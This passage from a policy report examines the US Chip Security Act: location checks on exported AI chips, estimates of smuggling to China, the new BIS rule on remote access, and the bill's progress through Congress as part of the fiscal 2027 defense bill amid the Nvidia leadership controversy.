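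The six firms may know better than most how goods go missing, but a mandate could also bring them customers. The same is true of GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology. In its February 2026 paper, *The Chip Security Act*, it urged Congress to pass the act and promoted "existing location verification technology" as the way to carry it out.

Chip companies have money at stake as well. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, who has served as White House AI czar, saying companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". So neither side's letters are good evidence on cost. CSET and the Congressional Budget Office have less to gain, and neither found the cost prohibitive.

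### What a location check would leave undone

A location check can show BIS that a chip has probably been diverted, but it cannot stop the chip from working. By the time anyone investigates, the server may be in China, where American officials cannot seize it. The main deterrent is the risk to the people and companies who sold it. AI Frontiers suggests that automatic geofencing could help, but this is the kind of control Reber warned about. Congress could not make the act more effective against smugglers without also strengthening the security argument against it.

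Flynn and CSIS would rather give BIS more staff and money. CSIS also recommends posting more American investigators in countries that smugglers ship through, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. These are sensible ideas, but they can be combined with location checks. CSET found that pings give investigators leads more cheaply than inspections do. Many of those leads would go unused without more investigators.

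**Chips already abroad.** The act would do almost nothing about chips already smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total. CSET calls the diversion "indisputable", and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was wrong when he said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

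The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues that Nvidia could locate chips it has already exported. A few engineers built prototype software for the H100 in weeks. But a holder in China would have no reason to install such software. An update might still help indirectly, because investigators would have fewer missing chips to look for if honest owners abroad accounted for theirs.

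**Chips that stop reporting.** CSIS notes that a chip may not be reporting because it is idle, since large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. The committee's grace period for checks and repairs should cover this, because an honest operator could turn on an idle server and let it report. It is harder to deal with a server that has changed hands so many times that nobody is clearly responsible for finding it. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after a resale. This could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

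Until November 2026, companies headquartered in China could rent advanced chips in other countries over the internet without a license. Selling them the same chips has required a license since 2023, even when the chips go to a third country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover the sale of computing power through the cloud. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

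BIS (2026) announced a rule in mid-November to control remote access to chips more like physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

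"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked buildings. Centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

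*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule also requires a license for the five countries with a high risk of diversion, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if monthly reports are filed.

The rule covers much of what a location check would miss, but it depends on suppliers and data centers knowing who their customers are. A front company that can buy chips for a Chinese firm can presumably rent them too. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between checking a chip's location, its user and its use, and the act's main mechanism checks only location. The rule does make that check more useful. More chips bound for Southeast Asia now need a license, so BIS will more often have an approved place and user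 to compare a ping against.

### How much the United States wants to restrict China

Better evidence could settle the arguments about bugs, costs and false alarms, but not the disagreement over what the controls are for. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would care for much longer. Miller likewise saw the White House giving more weight to American companies' market share.

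Since then, the administration has both loosened and tightened export controls, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to China but restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent chips elsewhere. People who mainly want the world to run on American chips will count every lost sale against the act, even if it catches smugglers. Those who mainly want to limit China's computing power will accept some lost sales, and may think a check that can only report a missing chip is too weak.

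## How far has the act got in Congress?

The Chip Security Act has cleared one House committee without a dissenting vote, but as of 6 December 2026 neither chamber had voted on it as a standalone bill. Its chance of becoming law that month depended on the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act and two related export-control bills in the final NDAA, and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still had to publish the final text and pass it.

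### From introduction to committee approval

Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills in May 2025. Cotton's went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, and Huizenga's went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. These committees handle export controls in their chambers.

Huizenga first tried to add the act to the defense bill in August 2025, when he filed a version of it with the House Rules Committee as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The committee decides which amendments the full House may debate. The NDAA became law that December without the act.

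The Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the case had given the effort "new urgency".

The bill's official record lists a recorded committee vote of 42–0 to send the substitute to the full House, and this is the result to cite. Bloomberg Law wrote that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, in which members call out aye or no without a count. Both accounts are probably right, because House committees often adopt a substitute by voice vote and then hold a recorded vote on sending the bill to the floor.

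The official record shows no House floor vote on the act, and the unanimous committee vote does not oblige House leaders to schedule one. In the Senate, a single determined opponent can force a bill's supporters to find 60 votes and several days of floor time. Many bills with broad support stall at this point.

### Why supporters turned to the defense bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that a president who dislikes one provision can block it only by rejecting the whole defense bill. West says President Trump "is going to have to sign" almost anything in the bill because he wants more defense spending and continued funding for the Iran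 war.

West slightly overstates the case. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it would rename military bases that honored Confederates and partly because it did not repeal Section 230, which shields internet companies from lawsuits over users' posts, but Congress overrode him. The Chip Security Act also faces a greater danger than a veto, since negotiators can remove a provision before the final text appears.

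Congress left another chip export measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the final National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. Senator Jim Banks's measure would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other restricted countries. The Senate had passed it in October as part of its version of the NDAA. According to Faisal, Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

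Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave a similar account at a Senate hearing in December 2026, partly transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). She said Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions" and had won another year without new restrictions.

Inclusion in one chamber's defense bill therefore means little until leaders of both chambers agree on the final text. They negotiate in private and can drop a provision without any member having to vote against it. The Chip Security Act had better prospects in December 2026 than the GAIN AI Act had a year earlier, because leaders of both chambers had reportedly agreed to include it.

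### Three bills in one package

Huizenga tried again in the House on 28 June 2026 with an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House passed its version of that bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July. The vote was 216–212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

Supporters were already making more visible progress in the Senate. On 15 July, *Tech*, a press item that Banks reposted, reported that the manager's amendment would contain the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. Banks and Warren had led the campaign to include them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with bipartisan support.

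The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.

**The MATCH Act** would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, giving them 150 days to align their rules with American ones. Its main targets are the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Under a softened version of the bill, both would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

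The Chip Security Act complements the other two. A ban on direct sales doesn't stop chips from reaching China through Malaysia or Singapore, and it may raise the price smugglers can charge, which would make location checks more important.

All three bills face significant opposition from the technology industry, but the companies have different amounts at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s there. The Chip Security Act does not itself forbid any sale, so it may be the easiest of the three for chip companies to accept.

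Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected concessions along the way. His estimate covers the bills as a group, so it does not give the odds for the Chip Security Act alone.

Others want all three removed. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026). Beijing denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported. Its objection is unlikely to change many votes, because both parties in Congress want tighter controls on China.

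The defense bill also had problems unrelated to chips. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own. The House bill also contains the SAVE America Act, a disputed measure on voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Negotiators would have to settle that dispute too.

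### How the Huang controversy changed the politics

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive around 12 November 2026, after news of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. He returned 11 days later. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive of connections to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). AP's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026) reported that Huang told lawmakers he did not believe she was a spy.

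The allegations about Megaspeed's chips matter more for the act than the relationship does. At the December hearing, Warren said that Huang had claimed to have counted every one of the chips, and that they were now reportedly turning up illegally in data centers, including a project in Shanghai. Huang says Nvidia did not knowingly sell to companies that diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

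If Warren is right, a seller's own count failed to reveal a large diversion. Commerce would then have good reason to prefer pings or independent inspections to company declarations.

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he told a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

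Huang blamed the leaks on the length of the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose machines go on to data centers and cloud companies, and he said there were leaks along the way even when Nvidia complied with every rule. He was defending the company, but his point also supports the case for the act, because if a seller can follow the rules and still lose track of its chips, someone has to check on them after the sale.

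It is less clear which new controls Huang supports. In his prepared testimony, he said that "America's national security comes first", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks brought up Nvidia's lobbying against his earlier bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. None of this commits Nvidia to supporting the Chip Security Act, though it now requires location checks from some overseas customers.

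Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, had just removed the last known obstacle to including the bills in the NDAA. Political Wire quotes Politico as reporting that Scott had backed them "for the first time" that day. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says Scott's approval was the last one leaders needed. Committee chairs usually have a say over provisions in their field that are added to the NDAA, and Scott's committee oversees export controls.

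The Senate package already included all three bills in July, four months before Huang resigned, so the controversy did not put them on the agenda. It probably did make them harder to oppose, and Marketplace credits it with "breathing new life" into them.

In a survey the Ronald Reagan Institute published on the day of the hearing, 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS. The result is more relevant to the AI OVERWATCH Act than to tracking chips in third countries.

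The act's supporters describe its purpose differently. Warren said exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to, which is close to what the House committee's text requires. Scott wants more than a location check, which could not identify a chip's user on its own. In a Fox News interview on 7 December, he proposed tracking equipment that would help identify where chips are used and by which companies, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

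### The administration's position

The Trump administration endorsed the general idea before Congress acted on it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan did not call for a mandate, but its aim closely matches the test that the House committee later adopted.

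The administration has been much less clear about legislation. It backed Nvidia's effort to remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and by mid-July 2026 it had not taken a public position on any of the three bills. The July press item suggested that including them in the NDAA might force it to take one. The December accounts of the agreement mention no endorsement from Trump.

Trump has been more open about supporting Huang. He called Huang twice while Huang was away from Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Vice President JD Vance also offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Steinhauser predicts a trade in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chip exports, but there is no public evidence of such a deal.

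The administration's attitude would still matter after the act became law, because Commerce would choose the verification methods and write the final rule. Some senators distrust the department. Warren alleged that it had cleared Nvidia's exports and reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. The Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Scott also wants testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS and would receive reports of missing chips.

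Congress may vote on the defense bill, which would give Commerce new duties, before hearing Lutnick explain how the department used its existing powers.

### What still has to happen

No final NDAA text appears to have been public by 6 December. Faisal wrote on 4 December that Bloomberg expected the text to be released as soon as that week. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only documents for the House bill, although such pages can be out of date. Banks said on 5 December that export-control measures from Cotton and other senators were "baked into" the Senate's NDAA. His statement is good evidence of what negotiators intended, but it does not show which version of the act they chose.

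Four steps remain:

1. Negotiators release a compromise text, which will show whether the act is in it and with what deadlines and reporting duties.
2. The House passes that text.
3. The Senate passes the same text, probably after a vote to end debate that needs 60 senators.
4. Trump signs it, or Congress overrides a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Scott said on 7 December that he was confident the three measures could pass that month. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and both stand-alone versions of the act will expire then. If negotiators drop the act, its sponsors will have to introduce it again and take it back through committee.

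Foster also plans a separate bill that would require licenses to operate advanced chips. Like the broader plan he described in 2025, it would go well beyond location checks.
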